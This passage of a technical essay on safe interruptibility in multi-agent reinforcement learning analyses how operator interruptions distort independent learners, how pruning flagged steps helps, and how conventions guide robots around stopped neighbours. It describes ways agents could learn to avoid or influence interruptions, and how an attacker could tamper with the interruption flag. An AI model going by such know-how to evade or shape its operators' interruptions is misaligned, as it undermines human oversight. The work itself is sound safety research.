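| Operator interrupts $b$ | 0.38 | 0.50 | 0.95 | 0.04 |
| $a$ has switched to 1 | 0.38 | 0.50 | 0.05 | 0.76 |
| $b$ has followed, and the interruptions have ended | 0.05 | 0.76 | 0.05 | 0.76 |

Neither agent has a reason to return to 0 by itself. Their average reward fell from 0.90 before the interruptions to 0.72 afterwards. Exploration is very unlikely to bring them back to 0. With a learning rate of 0.1, $a$'s entry for 0 would need about 14 successes in a row to overtake its entry for 1, and each has a 5% chance.

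Agent $a$'s switch was sensible while the interruptions lasted, because the average reward rose from 0.39 to 0.75 once $b$ had followed. The harm outlasted the interruptions because $b$ had adapted to $a$. If $b$ had been a fixed program that always preferred 0, $a$ would have relearned 0 soon after the operator stopped interrupting. Two joint action learners would have kept accurate values of 1 and 0.8 for the two matches throughout, and could have continued to choose the better one.

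In this game, $a$ switches once overrides take up more than about 53% of $b$'s steps. That threshold is high, but it depends on how much $a$ loses from a mismatch. If $a$ loses 10 whenever it plays 0 and $b$ plays 1, overrides on 4% of steps are enough to make it switch, and the pair again stays at the worse match afterwards. A car that relies on its neighbour to keep moving is closer to this second case.

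Independent learners can misjudge joint actions even when no operator interrupts them. *Optimism as Risk-Seeking in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2025) tests two agents on a grid where the best meeting point carries a penalty of 10 if the partner strays to a neighbouring cell. Learners that maximize their average reward tend to settle on a worse but less risky meeting point, a failure called relative overgeneralization. *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (2026) shows the same problem in Claus and Boutilier's penalty game, where a central controller immediately obtains the best payoff of 10 but greedy independent learners select the worst equilibrium. In both cases, the best joint action looks poor because the partner acts randomly. An operator who interrupts the partner adds to that randomness and always shifts it in the same direction.

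### How far the theorem reaches

Theorem 3 is a counterexample for independent Q-learners in a single game, so it doesn't prove that every learner fails. El Mhamdi and colleagues therefore say only that safe interruptibility "may not be achievable" if agents do not communicate at all.

For agents that keep one entry per action of their own, the same game gives a stronger result than they state. Take any learning rule, and let $f_1$ be the probability that it produces a particular next table after a reward of 1, and $f_0$ the probability that it produces the same table after a reward of 0. If $p$ is the chance of a reward, the next table has probability

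$$p\, f_1 + (1-p)\, f_0 = f_0 + p\,(f_1 - f_0)$$

Since $p = \frac{\varepsilon}{2}(1-\theta)$ varies with $\theta$, this is independent of $\theta$ only if $f_1 = f_0$, which means the agent would have to ignore the reward.

Failing the condition does not always lead to the lasting harm. Some independent learners discount bad results on the assumption that a partner's mistake caused them. *Lenient Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2017) describes a range of learners, from ordinary Q-learning to maximum-based learning, which ignores negative experiences completely. In the variant where matching on 1 gives a reward of 0.8, a maximum-based learner keeps its entry for action 0 at 1 however often $b$'s override prevents a match, so it never switches to action 1.

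Hysteretic Q-learning lies in between. It uses a learning rate $\alpha$ when a result is better than expected and a smaller rate $\beta$ when it is worse. If $\beta$ is a tenth of $\alpha$, the entries for 0 and 1 settle near 0.86 and 0.75 under the same interruptions, so $a$ stays with 0. It would switch to 1 at $\theta$ of about 0.73 instead of 0.53. If the operator presses at every step, this only delays the problem, because $\theta$ is supposed to rise towards 1.

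Optimism is dangerous in a machine that can hurt people, because a maximum-based car would value blind overtaking by the one time it went well. *Negative Update Intervals in Deep Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2018) notes that maximum-based learners are vulnerable to random rewards, and that hysteretic learners still drift towards poor policies when random rewards are misleading. Lenient learners ignore low rewards early in training, then gradually come to use averages for the actions they have tried often. That protects them from a partner's early mistakes, but an operator who begins to interrupt late in training would affect them much as he affects an ordinary Q-learner.

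### Interruptions that look like choices

A cleverer rule might seem able to recognise the interruptions and set them aside. Whether it can depends on what $a$ observes. Compare two versions of $b$:

- **Interrupted $b$** plays 1 on 5% of steps when left alone, and an override forces it to play 1 with probability 0.6 at every step.
- **Uninterrupted $b$** has no operator, and its own policy plays 1 on 62% of steps.

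Either way, $b$ plays 1 with probability 0.62 at each step, independently of what came before. So any sequence of actions and rewards that $a$ could experience has the same probability with both partners, and any rule that uses only this sequence will produce the same tables with the same probabilities. This remains true with more data, a longer memory or a neural network.

However, the best action for $a$ depends on whether $b$ is being interrupted. If it is, $b$ will return to 0 when the operator stops, so $a$ should keep playing 0, which will then be worth 0.95, compared with 0.04 for playing 1. If $b$ is not being interrupted, $a$ should play 1, which is worth 0.50, compared with 0.38 for playing 0. Ordinary Q-learning chooses 1 in both cases and a maximum-based learner chooses 0 in both, so each is wrong in one case. A designer who expects many interruptions may prefer the maximum-based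 learner, because its error loses about 0.12 per step here, while the Q-learning error loses 0.91 per step from the end of the interruptions until an agent readjusts.

*Online Security Learning in Cooperative Multi-Agent Systems under Hidden Byzantine Attacks* (Sun and Wang, 2026) proves a related result for hostile overrides. A central learner plans the actions of a team, and a compromised agent may secretly replace its own part of the plan. The learner sees the plan, the reward and the state, but not the action that was carried out. Sun and Wang construct two one-step tasks that produce identical records under the same pattern of overrides but differ in how much damage another pattern could do. Even if the learner knows which agent is compromised, any algorithm falls short of the best guaranteed reward in at least one of the tasks, by an average of at least 0.5 per episode on a scale from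 0 to 1. The theorem doesn't apply directly to the matching game, because an operator is not usually an attacker and the shortfall concerns worst cases that the learner never saw. But it shows that seeing the intended actions as well does not necessarily remove the ambiguity.

The argument doesn't rule out every agent that can't tell an interruption from a choice. A joint action learner can't, and it still meets the definition. So to learn accurate values, $a$ needs to know what $b$ did, but not why. In the matching game, $a$ could even infer $b$'s action from its own reward. If $a$ knows the payoffs, plays 0 and earns nothing, then $b$ must have played 1. The two-entry table discards this information. The reason for $b$'s action starts to matter when $a$ has to predict what $b$ will do next.

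### What could break the tie

The state sometimes reveals the other agent's action. Bob's car observes the position of Adam's car, so it can detect a sudden slowdown and treat it as braking. An independent learner that could infer every action this way would have the same information as a joint action learner. This inference fails when several actions have the same outcome, as El Mhamdi and colleagues note. The state can also reveal the interruption itself if the fallback is something the agent would never do under its own policy. Hard braking on an empty, straight road strongly suggests an interruption, but a fallback of driving slightly slower could easily be mistaken for ordinary caution.

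Timing can help $a$ tell the two versions of $b$ apart even if single steps look alike. They were indistinguishable because the override acted independently at each step, but real interruptions usually last for a while. Suppose that $b$ is still interrupted on 60% of steps, but that an interruption continues to the next step with probability 0.9 and a new one begins with probability 0.15. If $a$ keeps playing 0, it still fails to match on 62% of steps, but each failure is now followed by another 88% of the time, compared with 62% when the steps are independent.

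Gassiat, Cleynen and Robin (2013), in *Finite state space non parametric Hidden Markov Models are in general identifiable*, give general conditions under which such patterns are enough. Their model has a hidden regime that changes at random from step to step and determines the distribution of what an observer sees. If the number of regimes is known, the distribution of three consecutive observations determines both the regimes and the chances of moving between them, provided that

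- the observation distributions are linearly independent, which for two regimes means that they differ, and
- the matrix of transition probabilities has full rank, which for two regimes means that the next regime depends on the current one.

The persistent interruptions satisfy both conditions, and the independent ones fail the second. But the theorem identifies regimes only "up to label swapping", so agent $a$ could learn that $b$ has two modes of behaviour without learning which one the operator causes, or whether there is an operator. A delivery robot that often waits for pedestrians would produce a similar pattern. The model also assumes that the regimes keep their properties over time, which is not true of a partner that is still learning.

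A model of the other agent could supply the missing label. If $a$ knows that overrides occur on 60% of steps, and that $b$ plays 1 on only 5% of the steps where it isn't overridden, then when $a$ sees $b$ play 1, the probability of an interruption is $0.6/0.62$, or 97%. If overrides occur on only 1% of steps, the probability falls to 17%. Rare interruptions are therefore hard to infer from a single action even with a perfect model.

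The agent would also need a way to build such a model, and if it did so by watching $b$ during interrupted training, the model would include the overrides as part of $b$'s behaviour. *Think How Your Teammates Think* (2025) points out that many methods for modelling other agents assume direct access to those agents' trajectories, which isn't feasible when each agent acts on its own information. *ReCollab* (2025) avoids learning from scratch by matching a teammate to a library of known types. It watches the teammate for the first 20 steps of a 400-step episode, then selects a response once to avoid unstable switching. An interruption that began after step 20 would not affect that choice.

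### Detecting a change from behaviour

Recent experiments show how well machines can detect a change in a partner's behavior, though none directly tests an operator's interruption. *Belief Dynamics for Detecting Behavioral Shifts in Safe Collaborative Manipulation* (Naik, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) comes closest. Two simulated robot arms share a small workspace, and one switches without warning between helping, competing, blocking and a passive mode with minimal motion, which resembles an arm that someone has stopped. The other arm observes its partner's position and joints but receives no signal. After the switch, there were 2.34 collisions per episode without detection and 1.11 with it, averaged across detection methods.

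All methods detected every switch to within five control steps. At a tolerance of three steps, or 150 milliseconds, the best method without privileged information detected 86% and the worst 30%. Naik and colleagues treat this gap as critical for safety, but their collision figures give that view less support. Collisions ranged from 0.99 to 1.29 per episode across all detectors, so detecting the change at all seems to have mattered more than detecting it two steps earlier. The detectors were also trained on labelled examples of the same twelve kinds of switch used in the test, and an operator's fallback might not resemble any of them.

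Detection is much slower when an agent must rely on its rewards alone, as $a$ must in the matching game. In *Online Change-point Detection for Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Saberi Khomami and Vassileva (2026) monitored the total reward per episode of two cooperating agents and changed the task halfway through training. When they changed the reward function, their detector took about 250 episodes of 25 steps each to raise an alarm, after about 11 false ones. A simpler detector reacted after about 100 episodes but gave nearly 300 false alarms beforehand. A third, applied to the unprocessed rewards, detected the change in only one of three runs. The episode and false-alarm counts are averages over three runs, and the task changed, not a teammate. Still, an interruption that lasts a few seconds would be over long before such a detector reacted.

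Other methods rely on more information than an isolated agent has. *BARD-MARL* (2026) looks for faulty traffic-light controllers by examining every controller's recorded observations, actions and rewards after a run, which suits a central overseer. *Beyond Perfect Teammates* (2026) studies language-model agents that exchange messages and finds that an agent usually recognizes without help when a collaborator does not respond at all. Agents that never exchange messages cannot learn this from silence.

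An agent can also adapt without working out what happened. In the cooking game Overcooked, *CooT* (2025) replaces an agent's partner with one that has different habits, such as a preference for standing still. The agent regains its usual reward with the new partner in 3.67 episodes on average, and in six at most. Fast readjustment would shorten the harm after an interruption if the partner returned to its old behaviour. It would not help the pair in the matching game, where the agents have adapted to each other and each is already giving its best response.

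Detecting an interruption late can still help with learning, because an agent can wait before learning from its recent experience and discard the part it later attributes to an interruption. An interruption flag would let it do this reliably. In the matching game without penalties, discarding a random quarter of the interrupted steps would be enough to keep $a$ at 0. With the penalty of 10, $a$ would have to discard about 97% of them. A real detector also wouldn't miss steps at random. If it reacts to unusual behaviour, it will discard some of $b$'s own exploration as well, and $a$ will overestimate how predictable $b$ is.

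## Telling every agent that an interruption happened

If agents cannot work out from experience that the operator has interrupted one of them, El Mhamdi and colleagues use the interruption flag to tell them. The agents then remove flagged steps from the experience they learn from, which is called pruning. With pruning, independent learners satisfy dynamic safe interruptibility.

### The procedure

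1. All agents observe the state $x$ and act. An agent whose button the operator has pressed follows its fallback with probability $\theta$.
2. The environment returns a reward $r$ and the next state $y$ to each agent, together with the flag $\Theta$. The flag is 1 if at least one override took effect during the step, and 0 otherwise.
3. If $\Theta = 1$, every agent leaves its table as it is. If $\Theta = 0$, each agent updates its entry for $x$ and its own action in the usual way.

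The flag records only overrides that took effect, so a failed button press leaves it at 0. If it recorded every press, and the operator always pressed a button in some state, the agents would drop every step from that state and never learn anything about it.

The last step before an interruption carries no flag, and it leads to the state in which the interruption begins. As with a single learner, Q-learning values that state by its best table entry, so the coming interruption doesn't lower the state's value. If a programmer ended the training episode there, all later reward would count as zero, and the agent could learn to avoid that state.

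*Enter the Matrix* describes an agent that never experienced such shortened episodes, because nobody pressed its button during training. In a trial without interruptions, it earned a reward of 9,967. When a person pressed the button 50 times and steered it elsewhere, it earned 5,655 but never went to disable the button. Pruning aims for the same result when training does include interruptions.

### Why it works

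Lemma 1 of El Mhamdi and colleagues covers the steps that survive pruning. On these steps, the rewards and next states that follow an agent's action have the same distribution whatever the value of $\theta$. To see why, fix the tables of all agents and let agent $i$ play $u$ in state $x$. Write $v$ for what the other agents do, and add up the possibilities:

$$P(r, y \mid x, u, \Theta = 0) = \sum_{v} P(v \mid x, u, \Theta = 0)\; P(r, y \mid x, u, v)$$

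The right-hand factor is the environment's response to a complete joint action. As in the proof for joint action learners, it doesn't depend on $\theta$.

The left-hand factor is how often the others play $v$ when nobody is overridden. Agent $j$ escapes its override with probability $1 - \theta I_j(x)$, where $I_j$ is its trigger, and then follows its own policy $\pi_j$. Therefore

$$P(v \mid x, u, \Theta = 0) = \frac{\prod_{j \neq i} (1 - \theta I_j(x))\, \pi_j(v_j \mid x)}{\prod_{j \neq i} (1 - \theta I_j(x))} = \prod_{j \neq i} \pi_j(v_j \mid x)$$

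The response probability cancels. What remains is the behaviour of a group that nobody can interrupt.

Theorem 4 combines this with the earlier results. The proof for joint action learners required the reward and next state to be independent of $\theta$ given the joint action. Lemma 1 establishes the same independence when the agent knows only its own action, so the rest of that proof still applies. The exploration argument also still applies, because the bound on how often a group tries each joint action counted only steps on which no agent was overridden, and pruning keeps those steps. The schedule still needs the corrected $2m$-th root.

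The theorem counts time in surviving steps. By the clock, interruptions still slow the learning down.

In the matching game, when both agents had their buttons pressed and $b$ favoured 1, agent $a$'s chance of a reward after playing 0 was $\frac{\varepsilon}{2}(1-\theta)$. On unflagged steps, that chance is $\frac{\varepsilon}{2}$ for every $\theta$. In the variant where the operator overrides only $b$, on 60% of steps, $b$ plays 0 on 95% of the unflagged steps. Choice 0 is therefore again worth 0.95 to $a$, and choice 1 is worth 0.04. So $a$ keeps playing 0, $b$ has no reason to move to 1, and the pair returns to the better match as soon as the operator stops.

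### Whether the flag counts as communication

The flag works like a message because it gives $a$ a fact about $b$ that $a$ could never learn from its own experience. The agents still don't send each other anything, and they can't use the flag to agree on a strategy. El Mhamdi and colleagues seem to accept that the flag works like a message. They present their definition as suited to agents that do not communicate, but conclude that the two cars would need some shared norms of communication before anyone could implement it.

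To produce the flag, a working system would collect a report from each agent's controller, combine the reports, and broadcast the result. The reports are needed because pressing the operator's button sometimes fails to cause an override, and the agent's controller has the information about whether it did. This still requires far less communication than a joint action learner needs. In a group of ten agents with four actions each, describing the other nine agents' actions takes 18 bits per step.

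The flag can arrive late because agents can delay learning. A fleet of delivery robots could store the day's experience and use a log of overrides to prune it overnight. Agents that can't receive anything while they work could therefore still learn as Theorem 4 requires, as long as they learn from that experience only after receiving the log.

### When pruning misleads

The proof requires the term $1 - \theta I_j(x)$ to cancel, which it does because the trigger depends only on the state in which the step begins. If the operator's decision depends on anything else that affects the outcome, pruning can introduce an error.

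Suppose a car can take a short road or a long one. The long road is worth 0.5. The short road is worth 1 on 80% of trips, but on the other 20% the car skids, at a cost of 10, so on average it is worth −1.2. The passenger grabs the wheel whenever the car skids, and the designer deletes every trip on which that happened. The remaining trips contain no skids, so the car learns that the short road is worth 1 and takes it. In general, if a fraction $f$ of the skids carry a flag, the car learns a skid probability of

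$$\frac{0.2\,(1-f)}{1 - 0.2f}$$

The short road looks better than the long one once $f$ passes about 81%.

*Removing interrupted histories doesn't debias*, a forum post that El Mhamdi and colleagues cite, gives an abstract example of this kind. An operator interrupts the agent every time it enters a certain state, and the designer deletes the whole episode. The bias remains even if the chance of interruption is somewhat below 1, so that the agent still visits every state infinitely often, and more data doesn't correct it.

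Theorem 4 avoids the problem because in its model the operator decides whether to interrupt before the agents act. An override during a skid therefore flags the step that starts in the skid, while the earlier step that led into it stays in the data with its penalty. Deleting whole episodes, or the few seconds before each takeover, removes that penalty. Using long steps does too, because if a step lasts five seconds and the passenger reacts within two, the flag falls on the step that caused the skid.

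Many safety devices override an agent's proposed action only if it seems dangerous, which also breaks the cancellation. Suppose agent $b$ proposes a dangerous action on 5% of steps and a guard blocks nine out of ten of these. Among the unflagged steps, $b$ takes the dangerous action on $0.005/0.955$, or about 0.5%. Its neighbour therefore learns to expect the dangerous action about a tenth as often as $b$ proposes it, and will act on that estimate if someone later removes the guard.

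Circumstances missing from the state have a similar effect. If Adam brakes mainly when it snows, and the cars don't observe the weather, most of the surviving steps come from dry roads, so the cars learn speeds suited to those conditions. Lemma 1 doesn't cover this case because it assumes a fully observable state.

### How much data survives

If the operator presses every button at every step, the chance that a step is kept is $(1-\theta)^m$ for $m$ agents. The table compares this with a milder case, in which each agent is independently overridden on 1% of steps.

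| Number of agents | All buttons pressed, θ = 0.1 | All buttons pressed, θ = 0.5 | Overrides on 1% of steps per agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 81% | 25% | 98% |
| 10 | 35% | 0.1% | 90% |
| 100 | 0.003% | practically none | 37% |

The loss is tolerable even for a fairly large group when interruptions are occasional. But if they are constant, a hundred agents with a response probability $\theta$ of only 0.1 would learn from about one step in 38,000, and $\theta$ is supposed to increase, which would make that fraction even smaller.

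Much of this loss is avoidable, because the proof doesn't require agents to discard every flagged step. The cancellation involves only the other agents, so an agent can keep a step on which it alone was overridden if it records the action it carried out. It can also ignore overrides of agents too far away to affect its reward or what it observes next. If only four neighbours matter to each of the hundred agents, a flag that covers those four leaves $0.9^4$, or 66%, of steps at $\theta = 0.1$. However, each agent then needs its own flag, and the designer has to know which agents affect which others. Wrongly leaving out a neighbour has the same effect as missing a flag.

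### Missed flags

Take the matching game with equal payoffs of 1, and let the operator press $b$'s button at every step. Some fraction $\mu$ of the flags never reaches $a$. The steps that $a$ learns from are then a mixture of real uninterrupted steps and overridden ones that slipped through, and $a$'s value for 0 approaches

$$Q(0) = \frac{0.95\,(1-\theta)}{(1-\theta) + \mu\theta}$$

With $\mu = 10\%$, choice 0 is worth 0.83 when $\theta = 0.6$, and $a$ stays with it. At $\theta = 0.9$, the two choices are worth the same. At $\theta = 0.95$, choice 0 is worth 0.33, so $a$ switches to choice 1.

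As $\theta$ rises, real uninterrupted steps become rare but missed interruptions do not, so missed interruptions eventually make up most of the record. A better channel only delays this. With a miss rate of 1%, $a$ switches at $\theta$ of about 0.989, and with 0.1% at about 0.999. Since $\theta$ must approach 1, the method eventually fails at any fixed miss rate wherever the operator always presses. To prevent this, the miss rate would have to fall at least in proportion to $1-\theta$. If the operator leaves $b$ alone on half of the steps, the damage is limited, because those steps stay in the record however high $\theta$ is. With 10% of flags missed, choice 0 then never falls below 0.86.

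False alarms are less harmful than missed interruptions, because if the flag sometimes goes up at random when nobody was overridden, the agents lose data but learn nothing wrong. This suggests reversing the signal, so that agents learn from a step only after receiving a message confirming that nobody was overridden. If a message is lost, the agents then lose only one step of data. The benefit disappears if messages are lost more often when things go badly, for example because a collision damages the transmitter, since the agents would then discard the data from those collisions.

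### When an adversary corrupts what the agent perceives

The flag is part of what each agent observes, so an attacker may tamper with it. Åslund and colleagues study tampering with a single learner's observations. In their example, the operator can interrupt the agent in state $y$ but not in state $z$, and the best action in $y$ is a trap in $z$. From some moment on, the attacker makes $z$ look like $y$. An agent that always takes its best-rated action then falls into the trap and keeps repeating that action where the operator cannot interrupt it.

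Their remedy is to never let exploration fade out completely. An agent that still acts at random now and then will eventually try another action in $z$ and escape, but it will also act at random where nothing is wrong. With two actions and an exploration rate that stays at 0.1, the agent takes the lower-rated action on 5% of steps and needs 20 steps on average to leave the trap. If the rate stays at 0.01, it takes the lower-rated action on only 0.5% of steps but needs 200 steps on average to escape. An agent that follows the optimal policy with certainty in the limit never escapes.

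Åslund and colleagues reject plain random exploration because lasting randomness is dangerous next to a cliff. One of their alternatives ranks the actions by value and lets the probability of choosing the lowest-ranked ones fall to zero, which requires knowing how many actions could be unsafe. They also find that if every action keeps some fixed chance of being tried, the agent still explores fully and the button's failure rate can fall as $1/n$, where $n$ is the number of visits to a state. With fading exploration, the rate was $1/\sqrt{n}$.

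The results are theoretical, and the preprint leaves groups of agents to future work. Instead of disguising states, an attacker who controlled a group's flag could more simply raise it whenever a particular action turned out badly. This would delete the bad outcomes from every agent's record and teach the agents that the action is safe. Continued exploration wouldn't help, because the agents would discard the bad outcomes they found.

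### Tests with neural networks

There seems to be no published test of pruning in a group of neural-network learners. The closest work concerns single learners and their own overrides.

Conrad and colleagues, who trained the simulated drone with a memory, use a milder form of pruning. Their learner has two parts, an actor that proposes turns and a critic that predicts the return. The drone receives a flag after any step on which a supervisor replaced its action. The actor gets no credit or blame for those steps, because the drone never carried out its proposals, but the critic and the memory still learn from them. The researchers measured the improvement in safety against the standard design trained under the same conditions, so their results show the value of feeding the flag into the network but don't isolate the effect of masking the actor's updates.

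This form of masking does not satisfy the update condition. The credit for an action includes later rewards, so low rewards during an override reduce the credit for the action just before it. In training, the overrides began at random moments, and the drone could not avoid them. If they had depended on its behaviour, it might have learned to avoid them.

The same experiments suggest that an agent with a memory shouldn't forget an interruption altogether. When Conrad and colleagues reset the drone's memory at the end of an override, the drone collided more often, because the reset also erased useful information about the traffic. Freezing or blanking its observations during the override didn't reliably help either. A designer can leave an interruption out of the updates and still let the agent keep track of where everything is.

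Pruning is easy with experience replay, in which a learner stores past steps and trains on random samples of them, because the agent can filter the stored steps. El Mhamdi and colleagues' proposal to favour steps that follow a long uninterrupted period would also be consistent with Lemma 1, because it selects steps by what came before them and not by their outcome. However, few steps would qualify. With ten agents, all buttons pressed and $\theta = 0.1$, the probability of ten uninterrupted steps in a row is 0.003%.

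Other researchers use interventions to train the agent. *Human-in-the-Loop Methods for Data-Driven and Reinforcement Learning Systems* (2020) describes a system in which a safe policy takes over in dangerous states, and the learner adds the resulting steps to its replay store. This is compatible with safe interruptibility because the system has a single agent that uses a form of Q-learning, so pruning those steps would only waste data.

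Another approach is to penalize the agent for each intervention. In *The Geometry of Learning to Avoid Interventions*, Pronovost, Khetarpal and Srinivasa (2026) study agents whose only objective is to avoid interventions. In one test, a supervisor stops a simulated lander if it descends too fast near the ground. An agent trained only to avoid being stopped learned to stay away from the ground, so it never landed. With their own method, which also keeps the agent close to its starting policy, the agent landed successfully. They find that pure avoidance works well only if the interventions are informative enough to single out the right behaviour.

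Bob's car had learned a similar lesson when it closed the gap. But these experiments also show that pruning can discard useful information. When an operator stops a machine because it is behaving badly, the stop contains information about what he wants, and a pruned learner never receives it. A stop for rain or a blocked road contains no information about the task. The one-bit flag doesn't distinguish between these two kinds of stop, so a designer who wants agents to learn from corrections needs a separate signal for corrections.

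### Agents that never learn about a stopped neighbour

The main objection to pruning is that it removes the experience an agent would need to behave well around a stopped neighbour. Suppose following closely saves Bob's car some fuel, so while Adam's car cruises, the reward is 1.1 for a short gap and 1 for a long one. If Adam's car brakes, the reward is -10 for a short gap and 0 for a long one. Adam brakes on 20% of steps whatever the gap, and his car never brakes by itself.

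An independent learner that keeps all its data values the short gap at $0.8 \times 1.1 - 0.2 \times 10$, or −1.12, and the long gap at 0.8, so it stays back. Pruning removes every step on which Adam brakes, including the collisions. The learner then values the short gap at 1.1 and the long gap at 1, so Bob's car follows closely and hits Adam's car the next time he brakes, even though the learner meets the update condition throughout. A joint action learner would at least have kept the −10 in its table, under the entry for a braking car ahead.

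Even where nobody gets hurt, pruning lowers the agents' payoff while the interruptions last. In the matching game with payoffs of 1 and 0.8, a pair that prunes receives 0.36 less per step during the interruptions than a pair that has adapted to them, and 0.18 more per step afterwards. Pruning makes up for this loss only if the uninterrupted period that follows is at least twice as long as the interruptions.

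The agents could keep the flagged steps in a second table and consult it while a neighbour seems to be stopped. If interruptions last for many steps, the previous flag would be a fair guide to whether a neighbour is stopped now. But this would violate the update condition, because the values in the second table would depend on how the operator interrupts. An agent able to influence the operator could again learn that prolonging or preventing an interruption increases its reward.

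To answer the objection, the designer must supply this behaviour instead of leaving it to learning. A minimum following distance built into Bob's car would rule out the short gap, however the table rates it. Because this rule is the same for every value of $\theta$, it becomes part of the car's own policy, and the proof of Lemma 1 still holds.

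## Agreeing in advance how to behave around a stopped agent

Bob's car can keep a safe distance without help from other cars. At a junction or in a crowded aisle, how a machine should act around a stopped neighbour also depends on what the other machines do. El Mhamdi and colleagues think the two cars would need "global norms of communications", but don't propose any. Norms of behaviour could meet part of that need. If designers decide in advance how every machine acts when a neighbour stops, the machines need to communicate less when one does.

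### Conventions

The philosopher David Lewis gave the standard account of conventions in *Convention* (1969). A pattern of behavior in a recurring situation is a convention if nearly everyone in the group follows it, expects the others to follow it, and prefers to follow it as long as they do. There must also be an alternative that would have worked if everyone had followed it. Lewis adds that these facts must be common knowledge, meaning that everyone knows them, everyone knows that everyone knows them, and so on. Keeping right in an aisle fits this description, because keeping left would work too.

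Craig Boutilier applied the idea to planning agents in 1996. His agents share one reward and know the value of every joint action, but several joint actions may tie for best. El Mhamdi and colleagues cite him on ties because their own theory doesn't determine how agents should break them. One remedy is to rank the agents and each agent's actions. The first agent takes its highest-ranked action that belongs to any of the best joint actions, the second takes its highest-ranked action among the best joint actions that include the first agent's choice, and so on. Each agent can work out everyone's choices alone, so they need no messages.

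Two robots that meet in an aisle will both keep right if they both rank right above left. But each assumes that the other will do the same. If the operator makes one pull over to the left, the other still keeps right, and they block each other.

### Social laws

In *On Social Laws for Artificial Agent Societies* (1995), Yoav Shoham and Moshe Tennenholtz studied social laws, which a designer imposes on a whole group to forbid each agent certain actions in certain states. The designer lists the states an agent may need to move between. A law is useful if an agent can get from any of these states to any other by a lawful plan that works whatever the others do, as long as they obey the law too. The law has to forbid enough actions to prevent collisions while still letting the agents reach their goals.

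On a warehouse floor of 10 by 10 cells, for example, a law could make all robots move at the same pace around a single loop through all 100 cells. They would never collide, and each could reach every cell, though a trip might take 99 steps when the direct route takes at most 18. But the law works only while every robot keeps moving. If the operator stops one, the robots behind it must either break the law or collide.

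The guarantee covers only neighbours that obey the law, and an interruption can force an agent to break that law. A designer can avoid this by making the fallback behaviour lawful everywhere. But then every other agent's plan has to succeed even if a neighbour follows its fallback indefinitely.

Shoham and Tennenholtz proved that finding a useful law is NP-complete in general, so no known method solves every case in time that grows only polynomially with the size of the problem. They also identified some easier special cases. Even a small crossing has a very large number of possible laws. Suppose four robots, one on each arm, decide whether to enter or wait by checking which of the other three arms are occupied. Each robot can face 8 situations, so there are $2^{32}$ possible laws, or about 4 billion. If the robots also distinguish a stopped neighbour from a waiting one, each can face 27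 situations and there are about $3 \times 10^{32}$ laws, so it is easier to start from a familiar rule and repair it than to search them all.

If the agents learn, they must also follow the law while they explore, or a random action will eventually send one of them into an occupied space. Dynamic safe interruptibility requires the group to try every joint action in every state, but the model of El Mhamdi and colleagues lets the available actions depend on the state, so a designer can remove the forbidden ones and require full exploration of the rest.

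### Four robots at a crossing

Four robots reach a crossing at the same moment, one from each direction. Each is going straight on and needs 4 seconds to cross. The robots can see which approaches are occupied and whether anything is in the crossing, but they can't see whether an operator has pressed a button. Each robot must give way to the robot on its right and must not enter while another robot is crossing.

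The robot from the south has the east arm on its right, so it waits for the robot from the east. East waits for north, north waits for west, and west waits for south, so no robot moves, even without an interruption. Any fixed rule that treats the four arms alike fails here, because it sends either all four robots forward or none. The designer therefore adds a rule that north goes first if all four arms are occupied. East, south and west then follow in that order, and the last robot is across after 16 seconds.

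Suppose the operator interrupts the east robot, which stands still at the edge of the crossing. The north robot crosses, but the south robot waits for the east robot, and the west robot waits for the south robot. So the south and west robots never move, although the crossing is empty and no robot has broken a rule.

If the designer also let a robot enter anyway once the crossing had stayed empty for 5 seconds, south and west would collide. Both see north leave at 4 seconds, so both would enter at 9 seconds.

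To prevent this, the waiting times have to differ, and they can be ordered by arm because every robot can see the arms. The wait could be 5 seconds on the north arm, 7 on the east, 9 on the south and 11 on the west. All waiting robots restart their count whenever a robot arrives at the crossing or leaves it, so their counts begin together even if they arrived at different times. The south robot now enters at 13 seconds and finishes crossing at 17. The west robot sees it go, keeps waiting, and crosses from 17 to 21 seconds.

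| Interrupted robot | No rule for stopped robots | Equal waits of 5 seconds | Staggered waits |
|---|---|---|---|
| North | East, south and west wait for ever | All three enter at 5 s | Last robot across at 19 s |
| East | South and west wait for ever | Both enter at 9 s | Last robot across at 21 s |
| South | West waits for ever | West enters alone at 13 s | Last robot across at 23 s |
| West | The others cross by 12 s | The others cross by 12 s | The others cross by 12 s |

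How far apart the waits must be depends on how well the robots see. Suppose a robot may notice a change up to $e$ seconds late, and a robot that sets off may take up to $v$ seconds to become visible in the crossing. Let robot $i$ have the shorter wait, $T_i$, and robot $j$ the longer one, $T_j$. In the worst case, $i$ starts counting $e$ seconds late and $j$ starts on time. Robot $j$ then sees $i$ in the crossing only at $e + T_i + v$, and it must still be waiting at that moment:

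$$T_j - T_i > e + v$$

With $e = 0.5$ and $v = 1$, a gap of 2 seconds is enough. The shortest wait must also be longer than a working robot takes to set off, or the others will mistake a slow start for an interruption. A larger layout with twenty places and gaps of 2 seconds would need waits of up to 43 seconds. Random waits would avoid the need for a ranking, but two robots that each draw a wait between 5 and 11 seconds would set off within 1.5 seconds of each other 44% of the time.

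The rule works without an interruption flag because the robots respond to the empty crossing, whatever its cause. They respond the same way whether a robot was interrupted or has a flat battery.

### The fallback behaviour is part of the convention

These waits work only if the interrupted robot stops at the edge. If its fallback is to freeze on the spot and the operator presses the button while it is in the middle, the crossing never becomes empty. No robot's count then runs out, so the others again wait forever. If its fallback were to clear the crossing before stopping, the others would not get stuck.

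The convention must therefore include the interruption policy, which determines what a robot does when interrupted. Its neighbours have to deal with that behaviour, and their rules work only for the fallbacks that the designer considered. Dynamic safe interruptibility, by contrast, has to hold for every interruption policy. That is a reasonable requirement for what agents learn, but a convention cannot meet it, because no rules could keep robots safe around a neighbour whose fallback is to drive at them.

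Sometimes an operator has to freeze a robot in the crossing, for instance because a person has fallen in front of it. The convention then needs a second rule for nearby robots, such as backing away from a blocked crossing and taking another route. Nearby robots also have to recognize which fallback behaviour the stopped robot is following, which is easier if there are only a few such behaviours and they look different.

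The convention must also cover the end of an interruption. Suppose the operator releases the east robot just as the south robot's count runs out. The north arm is empty, so the ordinary rule lets the east robot go at once, and it collides with the south robot. A released robot should therefore give way to every waiting robot until the other arms are clear. Two robots released together would each wait for the other, so the operator has to release them one at a time.

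### Conventions that agents learn

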